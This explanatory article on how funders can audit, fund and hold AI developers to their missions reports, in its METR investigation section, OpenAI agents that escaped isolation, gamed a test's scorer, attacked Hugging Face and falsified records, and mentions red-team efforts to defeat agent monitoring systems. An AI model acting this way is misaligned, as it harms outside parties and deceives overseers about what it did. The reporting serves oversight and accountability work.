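In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the first level was achievable and expected the second to become achievable within months. They recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

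Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That would have been risky at OpenAI in 2023, when directors doubted what the chief executive was telling them. A funder who hears that a company has "passed an audit" should therefore ask how much the auditor took on trust. Even the cheapest level costs about as much as Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, so a confidential expert review makes more sense for a small research group.

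### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found and gives an unusually full account of what they could not check.

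On 29 July 2026 the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid what they did. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI supplied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

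The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had relayed OpenAI's earlier account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. Access to the agents' reasoning gave the public a better explanation of the attack than OpenAI's first account.

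OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. To check this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The extra visits led them to revise the report substantially, but they had no right to those visits and depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

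Many records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though this OpenAI model had itself taken part in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying. They did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. A competitor's model might have been less compromised, but using one could have exposed OpenAI's secrets to the competitor. A funder should want to know how much of the evidence for an important conclusion a person read.

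OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct extracts from the models' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but that is much better than guessing what a company removed. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

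The limited scope mattered when OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted an alert OpenAI received on 27 June about suspicious activity by its agents, after which staff on duty decided not to stop the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the investigators' period as 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on 26 June. The alert therefore fell within the agreed dates, but the agreed questions did not cover whether the safeguards worked. A funder could use the outside investigation to understand how the agents behaved, but had to rely on OpenAI to learn how its staff had supervised them.

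### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing access inside a developer, can see the records people have kept, as an investigator could after an accident, and can also watch staff make decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring such evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

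Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove information in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

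That last right helps funders judge what a developer leaves out. Even if they can't see a removed passage, they can learn whether an informed outsider thinks there was a good reason to remove it.

METR's access to Anthropic is probably closest to the second level of assurance described by Brundage and colleagues. The third level would require full access to the models and authority to examine any system or decision. It would also require several auditing organisations, but no other organisation has as much access to Anthropic as METR.

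Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that six people must leave much unexamined, but they can still establish a good deal if they choose a few important claims to check and report which areas they didn't reach. METR also lacks the government backing that bank examiners have, and is there because Anthropic wants it to be.

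On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, according to METR's *Updates*. METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports before it received the wider access, so the existence of these reviews doesn't show how much that access helped. The reviews also appeared two to three months after the period they covered. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in that time, although METR had evaluated that model separately before its release.

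OpenAI was further behind in October. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the company saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. The company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less from interviewing frightened staff.

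OpenAI was nevertheless letting outsiders do useful work. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. In March METR had published a similar exercise at Anthropic, which also found new weaknesses. This work doesn't fulfil OpenAI's pledge of continuing access, but a concrete test of one important safeguard may be more useful to a funder than general access to the company's offices.

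### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An auditor that depends on a company for money has a reason to judge it leniently. METR is funded by donations and does not accept money from AI companies. It used to accept donations from those companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier company. This is sensible, because an employee with shares could lose a lot of money from an unfavourable report.

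METR still uses the companies' models free of charge. During its six days at OpenAI, it spent about $400,000 in the company's computing credits. The investigators could not have analysed so much material so quickly without the credits, though these don't make METR's staff richer. METR could probably pay for the computing itself, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but donations can't buy access to an unreleased model.

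An evaluator's donors can have ties to developers too. Some of METR's money comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do honest work, but an unfavourable report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee.

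In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor specializing in frontier AI would struggle to stay below even the higher limit, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees and few companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the industry to find ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies being audited. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in those companies and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. A waiting period is a greater burden in AI than in accounting because there are so few experts.

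Developers still choose which evaluators get access, and outsiders can easily overestimate what an evaluator has seen. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement by METR that it had only tried out informal procedures with companies and had no formal arrangements. A donor who thought METR was overseeing all the leading companies might have taken its silence about one of them as good news.

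Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that, according to people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

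Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. It still requires newer evaluators to get its approval before publishing, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. A company may reasonably want to learn whether it can trust a new partner before lifting this condition. But until Anthropic lifts it, a favourable report from SecureBio is weaker evidence than an equally favourable one from METR, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

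The companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and later probed its systems, although the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. To limit the damage from a leak, METR shares details of unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who use code names (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

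Some of the proposed precautions would make audits less informative. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which would make it hard for staff to speak privately. They also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but an evaluator who knows two companies can tell whether one is unusually careless. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out in the institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have valuable secrets.

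### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord suggests that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC, which notes that questions about funding, access and reporting remain open. A company could probably satisfy that wording by hiring a firm to test one product for two weeks. Funders therefore learn little from a signature until the company names its auditor and publishes the terms.

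Illinois' SB 315 goes further by calling for annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits would make it harder for a company to invite auditors only in good years. They would also let funders compare reports over time, if the public versions contain enough detail. But funders making decisions before 2028 must rely on voluntary arrangements. Even a compulsory audit can be shallow if the company chooses the auditor and the standard is vague.

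California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a funder identify an auditor, but registration doesn't guarantee that the auditor is competent or has access to a developer's records. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

Amodei has proposed going further than any of these measures. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in June 2026 he called for mandatory outside testing for four kinds of danger, with a government agency able to block unsafe models. Evaluators would then no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to get access.

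### What a safety audit leaves out

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. As with the published ratings, a funder can't learn a company's counterfactual impact from such an audit. This is the other way certification can fail, when a certificate is true but doesn't serve its purpose. Cihon and colleagues compare one version of this failure to a waterbed, which rises in one place when pressed down in another. If an audited developer withholds a dangerous feature and its customers move to an unaudited competitor, the developer may receive a favourable audit even though the total risk hardly changes.

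A good audit can add to the harm feared by funders who think AI is advancing too fast. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will give people the confidence to invest in AI and use it more widely, which could speed up its development. The audit may still be worthwhile to these funders if it also uncovers dangerous practices.

An auditor also can't settle whether the best available methods are good enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that, even at the third level, the techniques the whole industry uses to control its models may have unknown weaknesses. A company could use those techniques faithfully, pass the audit and still lose control of a model.

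Funders could still ask auditors to answer more of their questions. At the second level, an auditor sees how a company allocates its computing power and could confirm, for example, that at least a tenth went to safety research, without revealing the total. Someone would first have to define safety research, since a company could otherwise count work that mainly improves its products.

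## Deciding whether to fund and on what terms

An audit takes time and money and may reach the wrong conclusion, so a funder has to judge whether it would improve the decision enough to be worthwhile. Foundations have long estimated the expected benefit of their grants. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Calculated Impact* describes how the Robin Hood foundation uses such estimates to compare charter schools with job training as ways of fighting poverty. With a little more arithmetic, a funder can also estimate the value of evidence, such as an audit.

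### An invented grant

The numbers here are invented. A donor is considering a $1 million grant to an AI developer. If the developer is beneficial, the grant is worth +40 in the donor's own units of good. If it is harmful, perhaps because it speeds up dangerous research, the grant is worth −30. The donor puts the probability that the developer is beneficial at 0.6. The best alternative, a grant to a university group, is worth +10.

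If the donor funds the developer without learning anything more, the expected value is

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12

This is slightly better than 10, so a donor who had to decide today should fund the developer. A donor who knew the truth would fund the developer if it was beneficial and the university group otherwise:

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28

Perfect information is therefore worth 28 − 12 = 16, and no real evidence can be worth more than that.

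Now suppose the donor can commission an independent audit that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whichever kind of developer it is. The developer is beneficial and passes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It is harmful and passes with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The chance of a pass is the sum, 0.56, and the chance of a fail is 0.44. The probability that the developer is beneficial becomes

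- after a pass: 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86
- after a fail: 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27

After a pass, funding the developer is worth 0.857 × 40 − 0.143 × 30 = 30. After a fail it is worth about −11, so the donor should fund the university group and get 10. The whole plan is worth

0.56 × 30 + 0.44 × 10 = 21.2

The audit adds 21.2 − 12 = 9.2 units of good. Since $1 million buys 10 units at the university group, those 9.2 units are worth $920,000 to this donor. The cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe cost $300,000 to $600,000, so one would be worth buying here. For a grant of $100,000, the same audit would be worth only $92,000, but ten donors with $1 million each and the same doubts could share one audit, which would be worth $9.2 million to them together.

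An accuracy of 80% is generous, because an auditor can't establish a developer's counterfactual impact from its records.

The developer may also choose the evidence, as MIRI largely did for its 2016 review. Suppose a beneficial developer still passes 80% of the time, but a harmful one can now pick material that gets it through 60% of the time. The chance of a pass rises to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the probability of benefit after a pass is only 0.48 / 0.72 = 0.67. Funding after a pass is worth 0.667 × 40 − 0.333 × 30 = 16.7. After a fail the probability of benefit is 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43, which makes the grant worth 0, so the donor again takes the alternative. The plan is worth

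0.72 × 16.7 + 0.28 × 10 = 14.8

The audit now adds only 2.8, or $280,000, which is less than the cheapest audit costs. The donor should be willing to pay up to $640,000 extra for an auditor who chooses what to look at.

### When to decline

If p is the probability that the developer is beneficial, funding it without learning more is worth 40p − 30(1 − p), which is more than 10 only when p is above 0.57. The table shows what the donor should do at other starting probabilities. "Decline" means giving the money to the university group.

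| Probability of benefit | Value of funding blind | Best choice without evidence | Value of independent audit | Value of audit on evidence the developer chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −16 | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −9 | Decline | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −2 | Decline | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Decline | 8.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12 | Fund | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 19 | Fund | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 26 | Fund | 1.6 | 0 |
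| 0.9 | 33 | Fund | 0 | 0 |

The donor should decline below a probability of 0.25, even after a pass, and fund above 0.84, even after a fail. The audit is worth nothing in these ranges because it can't change the decision. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* gives an extreme case. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, is almost certainly less cost-effective than GiveWell's other recommended charities. Finding out exactly how effective it is would be worthwhile only if the sum at stake were 7 trillion times the cost.

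Evidence is worth most to a funder who is close to undecided. GiveWell, which has much better data than anyone in AI safety, still pays for a lot more evidence. Its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* reports 18 grants in 2025, totalling about $39 million, aimed specifically at improving later funding decisions.

Waiting for evidence can also make a grant less valuable. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, now decides faster because transformative AI may arrive soon. In the example, the donor should skip the audit if the delay would lose more than 9.2 units. But a harmful developer will use the money just as quickly as a beneficial one.

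### Do invented probabilities mean anything?

The probability of 0.6 is a guess, and writing it as a decimal can make it look like a measurement. Two grantmakers have checked how accurate their staff's guesses are. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

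The staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that things they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. They were much worse at telling which events would happen. Events they considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight such forecasts. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and they usually scored their own, which may have made the results look better than they were.

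GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar check of 198 forecasts. Events that staff gave an average chance of 17% happened 25% of the time, while events they considered likely happened slightly less often than they expected. Staff and grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

These results suggest that a grantmaker's quick probabilities about milestones are a little better than guesses. They don't show that anyone can estimate the probability that an AI developer is good for the world, since nobody has been able to score such a forecast. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because they were often too vague to judge.

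The calculation can still show which guesses matter. The donor in the example should not fund without further checks because of an estimated probability of 0.6 that could easily be 0.5. But if an independent audit is cheap enough, getting one and following its verdict is the best plan for any probability between 0.25 and 0.84. A donor who can't defend 0.6 may still be confident that the true probability is in that range.

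The size of the possible harm is a more serious weakness. If a harmful developer would do damage of 100 instead of 30, funding it blind is worth −16, though funding it after a pass still beats the alternative. If the damage would be more than 170, the donor should decline even after a pass:

0.86 × 40 − 0.14 × 170 = 10 (using unrounded probabilities)

When funders disagree about the size of the harm, writing the numbers down will show them where they disagree, but it won't settle the disagreement.

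### Paying in tranches

A tranche is one instalment of a grant or investment, which the funder releases when the recipient meets agreed conditions. Suppose the donor pays a fifth of the grant now and decides about the rest after the independent audit. If effects scale with money, a fifth of the grant does a fifth of the good or harm, and the plan is worth

- the first fifth, paid blind: 0.2 × 12 = 2.4
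- the rest, paid to the developer after a pass: 0.56 × 0.8 × 30 = 13.4
- the rest, paid to the university group after a fail: 0.44 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.5

The total is about 19.4, which is far better than the 12 from paying everything at once but worse than the 21.2 from auditing first. So a donor who can get the audit before paying anything should usually wait for it. Tranches are more useful when there is nothing to audit until the work begins, or when the developer would run out of money while waiting for the audit.

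A grant's effects may not be proportional to its size. If the donor is well known, the announcement alone may attract other funders and staff, as critics feared it did for OpenAI in 2017. If half of the possible harm comes with the first payment, the value of the plan falls from 19.4 to about 16.5. If the harm is proportional to the payments but the developer chooses the evidence that releases the second one, the value falls to 14.2 instead.

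The first payment may also produce a disproportionate share of a grant's benefit. In August 2026, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* published AI-generated forecasts for 18 proposals in AI safety. For each proposal, an AI tool estimated the chance that outsiders would take up the work by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum requested or all of it. Donors tend to pick projects that would have succeeded anyway, so comparing these estimates separates a donation's effect from its correlation with success.

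| Organisation | Sums considered | Outcome | Chance with nothing | With the partial sum | With the full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $250,000 or $1 million | 250 members of parliament in G7 countries outside the US back its campaign statements | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $250,000 or $2.47 million | An outside body uses or pilots its methods for proving how a model was trained | 11% | 16% | 27% |
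| Timaeus | $150,000 or $589,000 | Two unconnected safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $50,000 or $171,000 | Official proceedings cite journalism it supported twice | 78% | 79% | 81% |

Giving GPAI Policy Lab a tenth of what it wanted would achieve nearly a third of the gain from full funding. For 17 of the 18 proposals, partial funding would achieve a larger share of the gain than of the cost. The Tarbell Center had the best chance of success, but the case for donating to it was among the weakest because it would probably reach its target without the donation.

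A donor should not rely too heavily on these figures. An employee of the company that makes the tool wrote the post, the tool did not contact the applicants, and nobody can score its forecasts until the end of 2028. The employee warns in the post that the tool gave too little weight to warning signs that would barely change the chance of uptake. A group whose work speeds up dangerous research could get an excellent forecast because many people would want to use that work.

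Different funders can also provide successive instalments without planning to. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus received a start-up grant of $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest in AI safety. Manifund was raising money when it gave this example, and a fair test of small first grants would include the unsuccessful ones.

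### What Anthropic's large investors pay for

Frontier companies already receive money in tranches, but the conditions have little to do with safety. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google would invest $10 billion at once and $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. When Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October, the public learned that these targets concern revenue, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Anthropic blacked out the figures, as securities rules allow for confidential terms that are not material. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in tranches of $5 billion, tied to milestones for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

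A company has a strong reason to release products quickly when $30 billion depends on its revenue. A mission-driven investor could attach safety conditions to its money, but they would have little influence if it invested a hundredth as much as Google. Such conditions are more likely to work with a small research group or a company in its first funding round.

One contract in the filing suggests an alternative to stopping payment altogether. Broadcom agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt notes as rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% for those issued during a "Breach Period". A grantmaker could similarly reduce the next payment by a quarter if a report is late, which is a more believable threat than cancelling a grant on which a dozen salaries depend.

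### Information rights

Information rights, which are contractual promises to tell a funder specified things, don't come automatically with a large investment. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, but Mint reports that Amazon's shares carry no votes and that it has neither a board seat nor an observer at meetings. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners. The filing also includes an investors' rights agreement, so it is normal for investors to negotiate for such rights even in a company this large.

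A funder should ask for information that could change a decision, and ask to receive it before making that decision. In the example, news of a failed audit would do nothing for a grant that the donor had already paid in full, though it could affect a renewal. The 2026 break-ins and OpenAI's troubles with its board suggest some useful terms:

- notice of any incident that affects an outsider, within a fixed number of days after staff first notice it
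- notice when a senior safety researcher leaves, with written permission for that person to speak to the funder
- copies of changes to the safety framework before they take effect
- access for a reviewer whom the funder chooses and the developer accepts
- permission to publish the reviewer's overall verdict

If a developer refuses all of these terms, the funder has to work out why, which is hard if honest developers often refuse too. A developer that offers another way to check the same facts deserves more credit. A court might not enforce such a promise, but a funder with another tranche to pay may not need one, because it can withhold the money.

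### Restricted grants

A restricted grant limits what the recipient may spend the money on. Such grants often appeal to funders who like a developer's safety research but worry about its products, though they may change the developer's spending less than funders expect. Suppose a developer plans to spend $2 million of its own money on safety research, and a donor gives it $1 million for that purpose only. The developer can spend the whole gift on safety, cut its own contribution to $1 million and put the $1 million it saves into its products. It would comply with the restriction, but safety research would still get $2 million, the same as without the grant.

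If a developer plans to spend $2 million of its own money on safety and a donor gives it $3 million restricted to safety, safety spending must rise by at least $1 million, because the developer can't cut its own contribution below zero. So a restriction is certain to raise spending on its purpose only by the amount that the gift exceeds what the recipient would have spent anyway. Anthropic can use the notes that Broadcom accepts from it only for chip rent and can't draw any cash from them, but they still free billions of dollars of Anthropic's other money for any purpose.

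The usual remedy is to make the grant conditional on the developer's total spending on safety research. The developer would promise to spend at least $3 million, including the donor's $1 million, and an auditor would confirm the total using an agreed definition of safety research. This works only if the donor knows roughly what the developer had planned to spend, so the donor should ask for the budget before mentioning the grant.

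Restrictions can also hurt a good organisation. Rethink Priorities, for example, couldn't use some of its reserves for operations. If a donor trusts an organisation's judgement and all of its work is useful, an unrestricted grant lets the organisation respond when plans change. If the donor objects to half of what the organisation does, restricting the grant may not be enough to make it a good idea.

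### Indicators agreed in advance

An adviser to large donors proposed a routine in August 2026. Before the funder sends any money, it agrees in writing with the recipient on a handful of indicators, and the recipient estimates the probability of meeting each one. They score the indicators once a year, including those the recipient failed to meet. A climate group that worked with the adviser gave itself a 60% chance of protecting a tax credit for geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029. It gave an emissions bill a 20% chance of passing the House of Representatives.

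The adviser wants indicators to describe outcomes instead of activities or documents. He had read a report that celebrated a project's 20 policy recommendations. When he asked, the recipient said that only a fifth had been even partly carried out. That may have been a good result, but the donor would not have learned the figure from the report.

Attaching a probability to each indicator discourages both overpromising and choosing easy targets. A fundraiser who promises five impressive results has to admit that each has a 15% chance, and an organisation that chooses only targets it is 95% sure to meet has to explain why it isn't trying anything harder. The funder should then judge the forecasts as well as the number of targets met. For example, a group might give five indicators an 80% chance each and meet only two. If the forecasts were right and the indicators were independent, the group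 would meet two or fewer only about 6% of the time, so the funder should suspect overconfidence. It would meet three or fewer about 26% of the time, so the funder would learn very little if it met three.

A recipient that wants the money has a reason to exaggerate its chances of success, and will face consequences only if the funder remembers the exaggeration at renewal. The funder should record its own probabilities before reading the recipient's. Groups with secret research can take part by forecasting milestones without describing the ideas behind them. The adviser treats a refusal to set clear targets as a serious warning sign. That seems right for a lobbying group, but basic research changes direction more often, so its targets may need to cover six months instead of three years.

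Someone who works at a recipient organisation objected that such a plan takes more than the half-day the adviser had estimated, and that the work multiplies when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. The adviser replied that the yearly scoring could take less than ten minutes. He agreed that funders should share indicators, and suggested they arrange this among themselves because a charity is in a poor position to ask. A funder can also pay for the checking. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* describes one grant to the charity MiracleFeet to treat children and another for intensive monitoring.

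Funders have little staff time to assess developers. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, which expected to give $1 billion in this field in 2026, or about $14 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation expected to give $250 million with two people, or $125 million per person. At those ratios, three indicators that staff read are more useful than an unread 40-page report.

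Indicators may reward whatever is easy to count. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang* warns that data on impact per dollar could discourage important work whose results take longer to appear. Good indicators can also mislead. One organisation reported that a person it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council, but the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week before the report.

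A funder can limit this problem by using the indicators to decide what to ask about, rather than adding them up into a score that sets the size of the next grant. A developer could meet every target and still make things worse, so at least one indicator should track possible harm, such as whether companies have used the developer's safety research mainly to improve their products.

### Paying after the results

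Retroactive funding means paying for work after it has succeeded. A funder announces that it will reward useful results, researchers or investors cover the costs in the meantime, and the funder pays if it likes the results. This moves the risk to people who may know more about the project. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and the reward for success is $150,000. A strong team with an 80% chance of success expects to receive $120,000 and goes ahead. A weak team with a 30% chance expects $45,000 and stays out. The funder doesn't have to tell the teams apart, so the reward solves adverse selection, as long as each team knows its own chances.

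Most researchers can't wait years to be paid. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* points out that the simplest way to reward results afterward is a prize, which mainly encourages a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Proposals for "impact markets" therefore let a project cover its costs by selling investors certificates, which are claims on any later reward. Supporters hope that thousands of investors would find small projects that no large grantmaker has time to assess. If only one project in ten succeeds, the final funder would also have about a tenth as many to review.

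The main danger is that an investor can't lose more than the price of the certificate. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that the certificates of an extremely harmful project are worth nothing, like those of a project that had no effect. If the invented developer's probability of benefit is only 0.3, funding it is worth −9, so a sensible donor would decline. But if a later funder will pay the full 40 for a good outcome and nothing for a bad one, an investor expects 0.3 × 40 = 12 and may pay the developer's costs.

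The later funder could promise to pay only for projects that looked worthwhile at the start. That takes discipline, because a project that turned out well seems in hindsight to have been a better bet than it was. Even if this funder keeps its promise, one careless buyer is enough to keep the price up. Another remedy is a deposit that the developer forfeits if it does harm. In the example, a deposit of 18 would deter the investor, because the expected loss of 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 exceeds the expected reward of 12. Insurance could cover larger harms, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe caused by AI.

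A team that was building an impact market replied that prizes and ordinary finance already reward risky projects in this way. They compared giving up on impact markets to giving up on self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. They are right that the problem isn't unique to impact markets. However, research that may speed up dangerous AI is a poor place to start, and funders who want to experiment can offer prizes for safe subjects instead.

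Retroactive funding works badly when results stay secret, because the funder can't see what it would be rewarding. The funder faces the same dilemma over paying for secret work as before, and investors also press the researcher to publish. A confidential reviewer could confirm the result, but the investors would have to trust in advance that the reviewer would recognise its value, which MIRI's reviewers found hard to do.

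Harms that appear late are even harder to deal with. A funder who rewarded OpenAI's early work in 2020 would have paid two years before ChatGPT, when nobody could know how much it would intensify competition between companies. The funder could promise to wait ten years before paying, but investors would charge for the delay. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year would need about $4 after ten years for every $1 invested, even if the project were certain to succeed.

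## Holding a developer to its mission after the money is given

If a developer departs from its mission after receiving the money, the funder's options depend mainly on whether the funder made a gift, a conditional grant or an investment.

### Who can sue

A donor who makes an outright gift to an American charity usually lacks standing, or the right to sue, over how the gift is used. The state's attorney general enforces the charity's purposes on behalf of the public. In 1997, Connecticut's highest court ruled that the Herzog Foundation could not sue the University of Bridgeport over a gift for medical education scholarships, because the foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms. The university had closed its nursing school, and the foundation claimed that the money had gone into general funds.

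Donors generally can't sue a charity to enforce the terms of a gift, which protects charities from a lawsuit every time a donor is disappointed. But enforcement then falls to an attorney general, who supervises thousands of charities and may not know what one of them promised a donor. There are exceptions, particularly for a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient has to keep to it. Many states let the person who created such a trust enforce it.

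A conditional grant is usually a contract, so the funder can sue if the developer breaks it, and may recover the money if the contract provides for that.

Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company can sue if the directors neglect the company's public purpose, because both are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. While a company is private, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of its shares. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, so 2% would have cost about $17 billion. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. Many mission-driven investors could afford that, but they would probably lose the case. Courts accept how directors balance profit and purpose if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible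 person would have approved the decision. The people the public purpose is meant to benefit can't sue to enforce it.

### How OpenAI's purpose changed

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, compares two early descriptions of the charity's purpose. The founding certificate in Delaware committed OpenAI to fund the development and distribution of AI for the public's benefit and to seek to make its technology open source "when applicable". The registration in California described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Chan Loui treats the Delaware text as the legal purpose and the Californian one as more of an aspiration. A donor who gave because of the line about financial return had therefore relied on the weaker document.

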